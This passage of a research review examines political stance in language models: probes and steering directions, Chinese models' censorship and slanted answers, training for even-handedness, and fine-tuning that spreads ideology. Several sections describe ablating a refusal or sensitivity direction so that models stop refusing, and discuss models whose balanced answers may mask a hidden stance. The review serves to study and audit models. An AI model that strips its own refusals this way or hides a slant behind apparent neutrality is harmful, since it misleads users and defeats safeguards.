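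Such tests could also show which part of alignment training causes the difference. Du and colleagues included in some comparisons a version of Llama 3.1 that other developers had trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Using the refusal direction from that version reduced the instruct model's refusals of harmful requests from 98 to 36 percent, a much larger drop than with the base model's direction. Fine-tuning on examples may therefore create much of the new refusal behaviour. Running Tam's prompts on the same version would show whether balanced answers also appear at that stage or only after preference training.

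### Functional and structural neutrality

Tam describes the instruct model's neutrality as functional rather than structural, meaning that it gives balanced answers in ordinary use but still has internal political structure that could produce one-sided answers. She compares functional neutrality to a mask because steering can still use the structure behind it. On her account, alignment training disconnected this structure without deleting it, much as other researchers have found for toxic language.

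The distinction helps in judging how robust a model's neutrality is, because a model may give balanced answers to every ordinary question and still produce propaganda when someone alters its activations. Tam is particularly concerned that if a model infers a user's party during a conversation, the inference might build up in its activations and shift its answers toward that party. She didn't test this, since her 84 prompts contain no information about who is asking. Placing the same prompts after conversations in which the user reveals a party would test it without steering.

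However, structural neutrality is a poor test of whether a model hides a stance, because a well-informed model can't pass it. The political knowledge needed for a balanced answer could in principle also produce a one-sided one. *How Language Models Choose Sides* argues that, in general, any model that can produce both of two outcomes should be expected to have a readable direction. A model with no default stance would therefore fail the test, just as a secretly partisan one would.

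Tam's base model also shows little sign of a stance that alignment training could have hidden. It leaned left on some prompts and right on others, and it wrote on behalf of both the Heritage Foundation and the ACLU. On these prompts, the instruct model no longer adopts whichever partisan voice the opening suggests. Its behaviour has changed, and it can still write in those voices, but neither fact implies that the model prefers one side.

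The refusal experiments suggest a way to look for such a preference without pushing the model toward either side. A researcher could look for a direction for balance, like the one for refusal, by comparing activations before balanced answers with activations before one-sided answers. The one-sided answers would be half left-wing and half right-wing, so that the direction favours neither. Removing this direction from the instruct model might make its answers one-sided. If those answers leaned consistently to one side, that would be evidence of a default stance. If the side changed with the wording, as it did in the base model, the training would have suppressed a habit of taking sides without hiding a preference for either.

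## Chinese models that avoid or reframe sensitive topics

It is easier to confirm that an experiment has uncovered a hidden fact than a hidden opinion, because nobody knows in advance which opinion on abortion, for example, a neutral model might be hiding. If a model declines to discuss Tiananmen Square in 1989, when the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing, but describes the killings accurately when asked in another language, it must have had the information all along. Some models from Chinese developers behave like this. Their training seems to make them withhold what they know or repeat an official line, whereas neutrality training might hide a political stance behind balanced answers.

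*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) uses these models to study how training connects what a model recognises with what it writes.

### Detection, routing and output

Frank tested nine open-weight models: four Qwen models from Alibaba, two GLM models from Zhipu, and one each from DeepSeek, OpenBMB and Microsoft. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini served as a Western comparison. He paired questions on subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party with similar questions about other countries. For instance, he paired Tiananmen with Kent State, the Ohio university where National Guard soldiers shot students in 1970. A model that avoids only Tiananmen treats Chinese politics differently, but one that avoids both subjects may simply be cautious about political violence.

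Frank describes the models' processing in three stages. In detection, the activations differ between sensitive and ordinary topics. In routing, the network links the detected topic to a way of responding. In generation, it writes the refusal, the official account or the facts. He argues that detection is much the same across models and that each lab's training determines the routing. The stages describe his results, and he acknowledges that other internal arrangements could produce the same observations. In these terms, Tam's claim that alignment training disconnected Llama's partisan structure from its text is a claim about routing.

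The models certainly respond differently. Frank put the same sensitive questions to four of them in Chinese and had people classify the answers:

| Model | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refused | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% | 19% |

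A row can add up to more than 100 percent because an answer can be both propaganda and factually wrong. Each row covers 32 answers, which seem to come from only 16 questions, each asked once normally and once after Frank had removed an irrelevant direction from the activations. Propaganda appeared in 29 of 64 answers both with and without the removal.

GLM-4-9B's accuracy shows that a Chinese developer's model does not have to repeat the official line. Phi-4-mini's evasions differ from typical censorship. Frank reports that the model refused only provocative wordings, such as the statement that Xi Jinping is an authoritarian dictator, while Chinese models refused even when asked plainly what happened at Tiananmen Square.

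### Why a probe can score 100 percent on anything

Frank's probes for politically sensitive topics classified the training prompts perfectly, but so did probes trained on shuffled labels and a probe trained to distinguish food from technology. A perfect score on the training prompts is therefore no evidence that a model has a special representation of sensitive politics.

This is because he had only 48 prompts, 24 sensitive and 24 ordinary, and each prompt's activation had about 4,096 numbers. A probe fits the labels exactly if its weights *w* satisfy *h* · *w* = *y* for every prompt, where *h* is the prompt's activation and *y* is 1 for a sensitive prompt and −1 for an ordinary one. With about 4,096 weights and only 48 equations, a solution almost always exists whatever the labels are.

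Two activations with two numbers each are enough to show this. Let them be (1, 2) and (2, 1):

| Labels we want | Weights that produce them | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | (−1, 1) | 1 and −1 |
| −1 and 1 | (1, −1) | −1 and 1 |
| 1 and 1 | (⅓, ⅓) | 1 and 1 |
| −1 and −1 | (−⅓, −⅓) | −1 and −1 |

If there are no more examples than weights, a probe can fit any labelling perfectly, so we learn nothing about the activations from a perfect fit. Some labellings become impossible to fit exactly only when there are more examples than weights.

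A probe trained on shuffled labels will fail on new prompts, because arbitrary labels have no pattern that could extend to them. But the other control, a probe that separates food from technology, will still work on new prompts because the two subjects really are different. A political probe that works on new prompts may therefore have learned only that questions about Tiananmen differ from questions about something else, a distinction any competent language model makes.

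Frank therefore trained a probe on all the sensitive topics except one and tested it on the topic he had held out. A probe can pass this test only if the topics have something in common inside the model. At the best layer, the political probes correctly classified 93.8 to 100 percent of the prompts on the held-out topic.

Such checks go back to the control tasks that John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. As Frank summarises their work, a probe's accuracy means little until researchers compare it with a baseline for how much the probe could have learned by itself. He adds a warning that with so few examples, this baseline is already 100 percent.

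Even when a probe is tested on held-out topics, it may be detecting either political sensitivity or just references to China, since Tiananmen, Tibet and Hong Kong involve both. The prompts Frank published with his follow-up study pair a question about Tiananmen with one about the Berlin Wall, and a question about whether Xi Jinping is a dictator with one about Vladimir Putin. A probe that detected only references to China would do very well on such pairs. A small test of 17 prompts suggests that the probe detects more than that, since questions containing "Tiananmen" received different scores depending on whether they were about tourism or about 1989. Testing a larger set of uncontroversial questions about China would settle the matter.

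The first problem mostly doesn't affect the American studies. Tam had far too many tweets for a probe to fit arbitrary labels, and Kim and colleagues' probes did badly on shuffled scores. But the food-and-technology problem does apply to Tam, because her probe may partly rely on the parties tweeting about different subjects. She could use Frank's test by training the probe without any tweets about one subject, such as immigration, and then checking whether it can still classify tweets on that subject by party.

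### Four levels of evidence

Frank proposes that anyone who claims a model encodes a concept should state which of four levels the evidence reaches. The American political studies compare as follows:

| Level | What researchers have to show | American political studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A probe separates the training examples | All the probe studies |
| 2 | The probe works on a category it was not trained on | Kim and colleagues (from politicians to news outlets); Hu and colleagues (from headlines to quiz items) |
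| 3 | Changing the direction changes behaviour | Kim and colleagues, Zhang, Tam, Gurgurov and colleagues |
| 4 | The way the model fails after an intervention reveals what the direction contains | None systematically |

Tam's cross-validation goes beyond level 1 but doesn't reach level 2, because the unseen tweets came from the same parties, years and subjects. The completions that stayed one-sided after ablation are a start on level 4, but five texts are too few to show what the direction doesn't capture.

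These levels rank the evidence that a direction represents something and that the model uses it. A party direction could reach level 4 in a model that favours neither party, so the levels don't rank the evidence for a default stance.

### What happened when Frank removed the direction

Frank ablated the political direction in four models and reports that all four stopped refusing. He writes that GLM, DeepSeek and Phi then gave factual answers, while Qwen3-8B gave false ones. He concludes that training had left the first three models' knowledge intact and added a kind of flag that blocked it.

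The counts for those three models support a weaker claim. They come from people's classifications of the models' pooled answers, 32 in each condition. For comparison, Frank also removed the direction that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

| Answer | Unmodified | Political direction removed | Harmful-request direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
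| Evasive in the party's favour | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Invented or off-topic | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The paper's percentages don't account for one answer from before the intervention. Accurate answers rose by only two. The comparison direction produced more answers that were at least partly factual, 25 versus 24. There were few answers to restore because these models already answered most of the questions. Before the intervention, DeepSeek refused 2 of 48 prompts, Phi refused 3, and GLM refused 5.

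The evidence that the political direction affects refusals is clearer for Qwen3-8B. The model initially refused 23.6 percent of 72 prompts, and removing unrelated directions, such as those for sentiment and formality, changed that rate by at most 2.8 percentage points. The evidence for a general direction is still weak. Removing a direction that Frank derived from Tiananmen prompts alone ended the refusals about Tiananmen, but removing one derived from eight topics lowered the overall rate only to about 18 percent. The shared component that lets a probe generalise across topics may therefore differ from the one that triggers the refusals.

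With the sensitivity direction removed, 39 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers described the wrong event, another 20 percent gave the wrong date, and only 1 percent were accurate. The model put Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen, and Waterloo in place of the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief period in the 1950s when Mao invited criticism of the party. Removing the harmful-request direction produced no wrong events, so Frank infers that Qwen3-8B stores facts about the topic along the same direction that marks it as sensitive, which he calls entanglement.

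His follow-up study complicates that explanation. He weakened the same model's representation of the topic in a different way, and automated judges classified its answers about Tiananmen as direct and factual. The earlier false answers may therefore have been due as much to the first intervention as to Qwen3-8B. This is a problem for any level 4 argument, because a model's failures can show what a direction contains only if they don't depend heavily on how researchers intervene.

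The best evidence of hidden knowledge came from asking questions in two languages, without any intervention on the model. GLM-Z1, Zhipu's reasoning model, answered all 32 sensitive questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, and its answers were detailed and historically accurate. When Frank asked in Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. Frank reports that Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions to nine models and found refusal rates of 10 to 60 percent, with stronger censorship in Chinese.

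Frank also applied Qwen3-8B's political direction to GLM-4-9B. It had almost no similarity to GLM's own direction (0.004, where 1 means identical), and refusals went from 5 to 4 of 48. He concludes that each lab's training produces its own geometry. But the same position in an activation need not mean the same thing in separately trained networks, so a direction copied number by number would probably look unrelated even if both networks organised the topic in the same way. The test does show that researchers can't audit one model with a direction taken from another.

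### When a model answers but slants the account

Many evaluations count refusals. Frank argues that these counts miss the more common form of control, in which the model answers with the official version of events. He calls this narrative steering, which is unrelated to activation steering. Google's Gemini rated the slant of each Chinese-language answer from 1 (neutral) to 5.

| Model | Refusals out of 16 | Average slant of the other answers |
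|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 4.83 |
| MiniCPM4.1 (OpenBMB) | 0 | 4.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 4.33 |
| GLM-Z1 | 4 | 3.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 3.54 |
| Phi-4-mini | 4 | 1.83 |
| GLM-4-9B | 3 | 1.08 |

Every model scored about 1 on the matched questions about Western events. Counting only refusals would rank Phi-4-mini among the most censored models and the two Qwen3.5 models among the least, but their slant scores suggest the opposite.

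Frank's main result concerns the Qwen family, where refusals fell from 25 percent to 0 between the second and third generations while the slant rose to its maximum. Across all three generations, however, refusals rose before they fell. Qwen2.5 (September 2024) refused 1 of 16 questions, Qwen3 (April 2025) refused 4, and the Qwen3.5 models (February 2026) refused none. Qwen2.5 rarely refused, yet its slant was already 4.33. Two of Qwen3.5-9B's 16 answers were also short censorship scripts that Gemini classified as close to refusals. The figures show that slanted answers and low refusal rates can occur together, but they are weak evidence that slanted answers replaced refusals.

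The scores also depend heavily on the judge. On 96 answers to a related test, Gemini labelled 43 as evasive in the party's favour, and the human coder agreed on only 14. Gemini tended to treat incomplete answers as political. Across all eight categories, human and AI labels matched just over half the time. Frank therefore recommends using the slant scores only to rank models, and he notes that nobody has checked the perfect 5.00 against human judgments.

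Qwen2.5-7B provides firmer evidence for his point. Human coders found propaganda in 94 percent of its Chinese answers but no refusals, so counting refusals would have missed the propaganda. A second coder largely agreed about what counted as propaganda (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

Tests of neutrality could have a similar gap if they check only whether a model declines to take a side or lists arguments for both sides.

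### Eight prompts and thirty-two

Frank also screened 46 models from 28 labs through their online services, comparing how often each one censored sensitive questions and their matched counterparts. His first screen used eight prompts of each kind, and 14 models appeared to treat the two kinds very differently. He then repeated it with 32:

| Model | Difference with 8 prompts | Difference with 32 prompts |
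|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 88 points | 9 points |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2024 label "0324") | 75 points | −3 points |
| MiniMax | 61 points | 0 points |
| ERNIE (Baidu) | −50 points | 74 points |

Most of the apparent effects disappeared, and ERNIE's reversed. Of the 38 models with usable data, 29 ended up within 10 points of zero, including all the leading Western models Frank tested except Amazon's Nova. Four still showed a difference of more than 20 points: ERNIE, Qwen3-8B, Nova and a model from Meituan.

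Frank blames the drops on noise, since one changed answer among eight moves the result by 12.5 points, but noise can't easily explain the largest drops. If each question had a one-in-ten chance of triggering censorship, at least seven of eight would trigger it in fewer than one in a million screens. The first eight prompts were probably unusual, or something else changed between the two screens, such as the service behind the model. A handful of questions is a poor basis for describing a model's politics, so Tam's smaller tests should be read with caution too.

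Small samples also distorted the measured similarity between directions. In Yi-1.5-9B, another Chinese model, the political direction appeared nearly the same as the harmful-request direction, with a similarity of 0.83, when Frank used eight pairs of prompts to define the latter. The similarity fell to 0.06 when he used 120 pairs. In GLM-4-9B, it was 0.93 or 0.16 depending on which political prompts he used. He recommends using at least 60 to 90 pairs before comparing directions.

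### What the follow-up found and withdrew

In *How Alignment Routes* (April 2026), Frank looked for the routing mechanism. He ran a model on a sensitive question but replaced one attention head's output with the output it had produced on the matched question. If this made the matched question's answer more likely, the head had been carrying information about the sensitive topic. He then made the opposite swap to test whether the head alone could trigger the avoidance.

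In Qwen3-8B, one head passed both tests. When Frank switched it off, most of the later heads he was tracking contributed less toward refusal. He calls this head a gate, meaning that it detects the topic and triggers other heads that amplify the signal. None of 10,000 randomised comparisons matched the effect, so it was very unlikely to be chance. But swapping the head's output closed only 1.1 percent of the gap between the model's responses to the two questions, so most of the routing must happen elsewhere or be spread over many components.

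*How Alignment Routes* claimed much more in an early version than it does now. Frank originally reported the same gate-and-amplifier pattern in twelve models from six labs, and the abstract on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, still includes that claim. In the current version, Frank claims a full analysis of only three models and describes the heads found in the other nine as candidates. Frank also stated originally that models which respond differently encode the topic identically, but now claims only that a probe can read the topic in each of them, not that they share a direction or code.

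He also tested whether the internal effects change what a model writes. In Gemma 2 2B, intervening on the relevant heads reduced refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29. In Phi-4-mini, switching off the gate alone left 32 refusals out of 33, while intervening on a larger group of heads left 14. The Phi-4-mini refusals were evidently of harmful requests, since that model rarely refuses political questions, so this evidence is more relevant to safety training than to censorship.

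Frank also checked the kind of internal score that Tam relies on. Across all of Frank's interventions on Phi-4-mini, the shift in such a score had a correlation of 0.43 with whether the model refused. Within each type of intervention, the correlation was −0.09, with a wide margin of error. The score gave a rough idea of which interventions worked but didn't predict which prompts the model would refuse, so Frank stopped treating it as a substitute for reading the answers.

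The answers are also hard to classify. In the follow-up, human raters checked only whether an answer was a refusal, so AI judges alone decided which answers were factual and which were slanted. In one run of 120 political questions to Qwen3-8B, an automatic count found 9 refusals, one rater found 22 and another found 44. In a smaller screen of the Qwen family, refusal rates rose and fell as before, at 4, 33 and 0 percent, but the slant score for Qwen2.5 was 2.62, compared with 4.33 in the March study.

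### Recognising a topic and having a view on it

Frank's political direction separates questions about Tiananmen from questions about other subjects, but not a dissident's account of 1989 from a party official's. A model has to recognise the topic whether it condemns the killings, defends them or refuses to discuss them, so researchers can't infer from detection which it would do. To look for a view, they would have to compare texts that take opposite sides on the same topic, as Hu and colleagues did for American issues.

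Frank's probes detect sensitivity across many topics, but Qwen3-8B's refusals were concentrated on one. Of 120 sensitive questions, the model refused all eight about Tiananmen and only one of the other 112. AI judges classified every answer about Hong Kong as factual.

Frank's example of detection without routing is Yi-1.5-9B. Probes detect sensitive topics in the model, but it refused none of the sensitive questions in English and about 6 percent in Chinese. The example relies on refusals, which Frank warns against using as a measure, and his table of slant scores does not include Yi. The model may be giving the official account without refusing.

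A model that repeats the official line whenever someone asks in Chinese has a default stance in one sense, because its answers favour a side without any instruction to speak for anyone. But GLM-Z1 answers differently in English, and nobody assigned it a role in either language, so we'd have to decide which answers express its stance. The English answers are accurate, which makes them a better guide to the model's knowledge, but not necessarily to its stance.

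The official line may come from pretraining rather than alignment training. Chinese-language text written under censorship probably contains many official accounts and few others, so a base model could learn to continue Chinese questions in that style. Frank attributes the routing to post-training, but he compares finished models from different labs. Asking the base and instruct versions of one model the same questions, as Tam did with Llama, would show when the slant appears.

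His strongest evidence also depends on having a factual record to check answers against, which opinions lack. When GLM-Z1 describes the events of 1989 correctly in English, the accurate details show that the model had learned them. When Qwen3-8B answers a question about Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor, the answer is too obviously wrong to be mistaken for a hidden belief. But if steering makes an American assistant argue against abortion access, the argument could read the same whether the model had been hiding that opinion or the steering had created it.

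## Training for even-handedness, and political fine-tuning that spreads

Meta's alignment training turned Llama 3.1 into a general assistant, and the model's balanced answers on politics may have been a by-product. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically to be even-handed. They wanted to remove what they call covert political bias, where a model treats counterpart subjects from opposite sides of politics differently, through its tone, emphasis, caveats or willingness to help, without openly taking a position. Each answer may be defensible on its own, so the bias shows only when someone compares answers.

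### Scoring a pair of answers

Their test has 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. The model has to write about how good, bad, right or wrong each subject is, in five different wordings, which makes 1,000 pairs of requests. GPT-5.5 then judges the answers in two ways:

- For Sentiment Consistency, it reads both answers together and rates the asymmetry between them from 0 (none) to 2 (frequent). It has a list of 38 techniques to look for, including loaded words, selective sourcing and extra scepticism toward one side.
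- For Helpfulness Consistency, it reads each answer separately and rates it from 0 (unhelpful) to 2 (helpful). Refusals, heavy hedging and moralising lower the rating.

In the paper's main example, GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm when asked to criticise Christianity, and blamed the religion, its teachings and its authorities. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to write a blanket attack on any religion and offered a shorter critique that blamed theocratic government, extremist movements and patriarchal interpretations.

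Suppose the judge finds frequent asymmetry here, and rates the first answer helpful and the second partially helpful. If each percentage is the share of the best possible score, this pair gets 0 percent for sentiment and 75 percent for helpfulness. Other ways of answering would score as follows:

| Answers to the two requests | Sentiment | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Full critique of one religion, partial critique of the other | 0% | 75% |
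| Full critique of one religion, refusal for the other | 0% | 50% |
| Partial critique of both | 100% | 50% |
| Full critique of both | 100% | 100% |

The helpfulness score doesn't measure consistency, because a model that fully helps one side and refuses the other gets the same 50 percent as a model that half-helps both. The sentiment score has to detect that difference. But it doesn't show which side a model favours, so a model that always favours the left can score the same as one that favours each side half the time.

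To score perfectly on both measures, a model must write equally forceful one-sided text for either side when asked. This differs from functional neutrality. It is also incompatible with structural neutrality, because the model must still be able to argue each side.

Some of the pairs are questionable. One matches systemic racism with rugged individualism. A fair-minded writer asked to explain how good each is would probably treat them differently, and the test would count that difference as bias.

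### Rewarding balance and helpfulness

Unlike the test, the training never compares paired answers. Phan and colleagues collected about 500 political topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and wrote two sets of 500 prompts. Prompts in the helpfulness set ask how good or bad a position or person is. Gemini 3.1 Pro rates each answer from 0 to 5, and the reward rises from −4 for a refusal to 2 for a fully helpful answer.

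Prompts in the sentiment set simply say "Tell me about" a topic. For each topic, Gemini first wrote two reference answers, or anchors. For one it had instructions to act as a secret left-wing activist who appears neutral, and for the other as a secret right-wing activist. It then places the trained model's answer on a scale from 1 (like the left anchor) to 5 (like the right anchor), with 3 as the balanced midpoint, and rates its helpfulness from 0 to 2. The reward multiplies a number for balance by a number for helpfulness:

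| Position between the anchors | Broken answer (× 0) | Fence-sitting (× 1) | Helpful (× 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 5, clear slant (1) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 or 4, slight slant (2) | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 3, balanced (4) | 0 | 4 | 12 |

The multiplication is meant to stop the model from earning a high reward by saying nothing. It also gives a helpful answer with a slight slant a higher reward (6) than a balanced but noncommittal one (4).

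The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning, which makes answers with higher rewards more likely. They used both sets of prompts because the model could exploit either reward alone. It could earn the sentiment reward by being uniformly cautious, or the helpfulness reward by agreeing with whatever the prompt suggests.

### What the training changed

| | Qwen3-14B before | Qwen3-14B after | Best other model (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
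|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment Consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% | 47.4% |
| Helpfulness Consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% | 87.6% |

Sentiment scores also rose when three other models served as judges, from 17–23 percent before training to 45–60 percent after. On Anthropic's test of even-handedness, which uses different prompts, the score rose from 82 to 98 percent.

Instructions alone were less effective. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the guidance on even-handedness that Anthropic publishes for its chat website, the sentiment score rose from 39.3 to 50.8 percent, but helpfulness fell from 64.3 to 52.4 percent.

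Qwen was still far from symmetrical after training. Its sentiment score of 61.5 percent corresponds to an average asymmetry of 0.77 on the scale from 0 to 2. Since no pair can score above 2, at least 38 percent of the pairs must have shown some asymmetry.

Phan and colleagues name three limits. First, the anchors are synthetic, so if Gemini's left-wing answers are subtler than its right-wing ones, the model learns to treat an off-centre midpoint as "balanced". The researchers audited the anchors and found that 97.6 percent of the pairs differed enough to be usable, but two answers can be easy to tell apart without being equally far from the centre. Second, the topics come from American and Western politics. Third, each conversation has only one question, so the test would miss a bias that develops after a user has revealed an opinion.

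The training also affected tasks it didn't include. In one such task, Qwen had to choose which of two policies it would prefer the American government to adopt, with no option to decline. The researchers placed its choices on an axis derived from a model's imitations of 38 politicians and party platforms, where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at 9.5. The training moved Qwen from −8.1 to −5.0, closer to the middle but still clearly on the Democratic side.

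Another task used Qwen's choices between outcomes to estimate how much weight it gives different people's lives. Before training, the weight it gave people of various political orientations typically differed from the weight it gave moderates by a factor of about 28. After training, the factor was about 5.

A model that writes even-handedly but picks mostly Democratic policies when forced to choose may seem to have a hidden stance. The forced choices are some evidence of a lean that the training didn't eliminate. But those choices also shifted after training, so the training probably did more than teach Qwen how to word an essay.

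Phan and colleagues evaluated only what the model wrote and chose. They report no analysis of its activations and did not check, for example, whether policy features stopped activating, as five did in Tam's comparison of the Llama versions. We therefore can't tell from the study whether the training removed a political lean or hid it.

### Right-wing economics, and then everything else

Training on a thousand prompts about politics changed how Qwen valued lives, and other experiments have produced wider effects with even less training. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to 200 economics questions, then fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set. The answers are in dry academic prose, keep to economics, and pass OpenAI's moderation. The right-leaning answer on the best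 tax base, for example, includes a warning that taxing capital distorts investment, while the left-leaning one includes the point that capital income is concentrated among the rich.

The researchers then asked the models about other subjects. A language model rated the political lean of each answer, and the researchers subtracted the average rating of the original GPT-4.1. Negative numbers are shifts to the right. For comparison, they also gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the training examples in its prompt, with an instruction to keep the same perspective and values on every topic.

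| Subject of the test questions | Trained right | Five right-leaning examples | Trained left | Five left-leaning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics (new questions) | −0.26 | −0.21 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Criminal justice | −0.28 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Environment and nature | −0.32 | −0.08 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Non-Western politics | −0.26 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Cultural taste | −0.14 | −0.03 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

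Training on economics moved answers about criminal justice and the environment roughly as far as it moved answers about economics. It even shifted preferences about everyday things such as food and holidays, though by less.

The researchers asked eight open questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?", 20 times each. A judge model rated 28 percent of the right-trained model's answers extreme, compared with none of the original model's. The 28 percent figure is uncertain because there were only eight questions, and its 95 percent interval runs from 7 to 48 percent. The left-trained model gave extreme answers to these questions only 1 percent of the time, though it was more open to political violence when prompts pushed it that way. A model trained on 100 conversational answers about music, written in the voice of a conservative country music fan, gave extreme answers 51 percent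 of the time.

When the five examples in the prompt were about left-leaning economics, GPT-4.1 moved to the left on every subject in the table. Right-leaning economics examples moved it to the right on economics but hardly at all on other subjects, and slightly to the left on criminal justice. Examples in the voice of a snobbish classical music professor also moved it to the left on most subjects, including by 0.19 on criminal justice.

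One explanation is that GPT-4.1 leans left by default, and any encouragement to be opinionated brings this out unless the examples point firmly to the right. That would be evidence on whether neutrality training hides a political stance, because the music examples didn't push the model toward either party. But GPT-4.1 may also have inferred that a music professor would hold left-wing views, in which case the lean belongs to the professor character.

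### Ruling out simpler explanations

Fine-tuning can change a model in many ways, so Graham and colleagues checked whether the shift was specifically political. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. The politically fine-tuned models had not become generally worse either, since they scored within one percentage point of GPT-4.1 on a test of school mathematics.

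The pattern also appeared when the models chose between two printed answers, so the judge model didn't create it either. On an existing survey-based benchmark, where positive scores are further left, the score moved slightly in the expected directions, from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-wing training and to 0.07 after left-wing training.

The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma 3 12B, where the average shifts were −0.04 and 0.09. It also weakened in GPT-4.1 when the researchers mixed the economics answers with an equal number of ordinary assistant answers. The left-trained model kept about half its shift and still differed significantly from the original on all ten subjects outside economics, while the right-trained model differed significantly on only two.

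Even training on balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right. The researchers infer that balanced writing about economics still carries right-wing associations. Alternatively, GPT-4.1 may start left of centre, so balanced examples pull it toward the middle. Training on balanced answers about a subject without right-wing associations would help distinguish these explanations.

GPT-4.1's alignment training had normally kept it from volunteering extreme views, and 200 examples were enough to change that. The researchers could move the model in either direction by choosing the examples, just as Tam could by choosing the sign of a steering direction, so these results don't reveal an opinion that GPT-4.1 had been hiding.

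### Finding political neurons

Because OpenAI doesn't release GPT-4.1's weights, outside researchers can't see what changed inside it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of such spread in four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and two Qwen 2.5 models. (This team is unrelated to Zhang's solo work on judging and voting.) They studied individual neurons, the intermediate numbers that an MLP computes before it adds its result to the activation.

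For each of six topics, including crime, race and the economy, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on left-leaning answers and another on right-leaning answers. They ran both copies on the same text and compared each neuron's values. If *r* is the neuron's value in the right-leaning copy at a given token and *l* its value in the left-leaning copy, the neuron's score is

score = √(average of (*r* − *l*)² over all the answers' tokens)

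In the main experiments, they kept roughly the top 5 percent of neurons for each topic. Neurons on all six lists are called "general political neurons", and the rest, including any on five lists, are called "topic-specific". The general neurons made up about 4.35 percent of all neurons and the topic-specific ones about 0.65 percent, so the six lists were nearly the same. Most of the selected neurons were in the last layers.

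We would expect this overlap if the same neurons handled politics across topics, but the score has two weaknesses. First, it squares each difference, which removes the sign. A neuron whose values differ by 2, 2, 2 and 2 at four tokens gets a score of 2, and so does one whose values differ by 2, −2, 2 and −2, although only the first is consistently higher in the right-leaning copy. Second, the score isn't adjusted for how much a neuron normally varies, so neurons with large values may top every list because any fine-tuning changes them most. Comparing two copies trained on, say, different cooking styles would show how many of these neurons are political.

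Stronger evidence comes from activation patching, in which researchers copy selected values from one model into another while the second generates text. When Zhang and colleagues copied the general neurons' values from a right-leaning version of the model into the original, its answers moved to the right on all six topics. When they copied topic-specific neurons' values, the answers moved mainly on the matching topic. They show these results only in charts and don't describe patching randomly chosen neurons for comparison. The experiment supports the claim that the general neurons can carry a political lean from topic to topic, but it doesn't show that other neurons can't.

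The prompt asked the original models for a response with "a leaning perspective" but didn't name a side, and GPT-4o mini classified each response as left (−1) or right (1). Across four models and six topics, 23 of the 24 averages were to the left. Llama 3.1 8B's averages ranged from −0.21 on science to −0.78 on race and the economy. If every response received one of the two labels, −0.78 means that 89 percent were left-leaning.

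This comes close to a test that makes a model take a side without choosing the side for it. The result suggests that the models lean left by default when forced to choose, though this may depend on the questions. The judge had no neutral option, so it had to assign even balanced answers to a side. Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether they used base or instruct versions, so the result is weak evidence about what stance remains after neutrality training.

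### Freezing the neurons during training

If the general neurons cause the spread, preventing training from changing them should limit it. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on right-leaning answers about one topic while freezing the output weights of the general neurons. They measured spread as the typical change in the model's stance on the other five topics (the root mean square, on the scale from −1 to 1). As a control, they froze randomly chosen neurons instead. These are the averages over the six training topics:

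| Model | Nothing frozen | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen | Reduction from freezing general neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 38% |

The paper reports a reduction of 20 percent. For three of the models, that figure matches the absolute drop in the spread, so the proportional reduction is larger. A drop from 0.63 to 0.42, for example, is a reduction of one third. The researchers report that the models still learned the intended stance on the training topic.

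This is the most convincing part of the study because it includes a random control. Freezing the same kind of weights elsewhere did almost nothing, so the selected neurons matter for the spread. But freezing them still left at least 60 percent of the spread in every model, so most of it remains unexplained.

Freezing more neurons limited the spread less. When the researchers loosened the threshold so that each topic's list held 25 percent of the neurons, the average spread in Llama 3.1 8B rose back to 0.58, almost as high as with nothing frozen. They suggest that a looser threshold separates the two kinds of neuron less precisely. But the larger set still contains the original general neurons, so freezing it should block at least the same changes. Perhaps training produces the spread through other neurons when too many are frozen. If so, the spread doesn't depend on one fixed set of neurons.

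### A shared political component or a new persona

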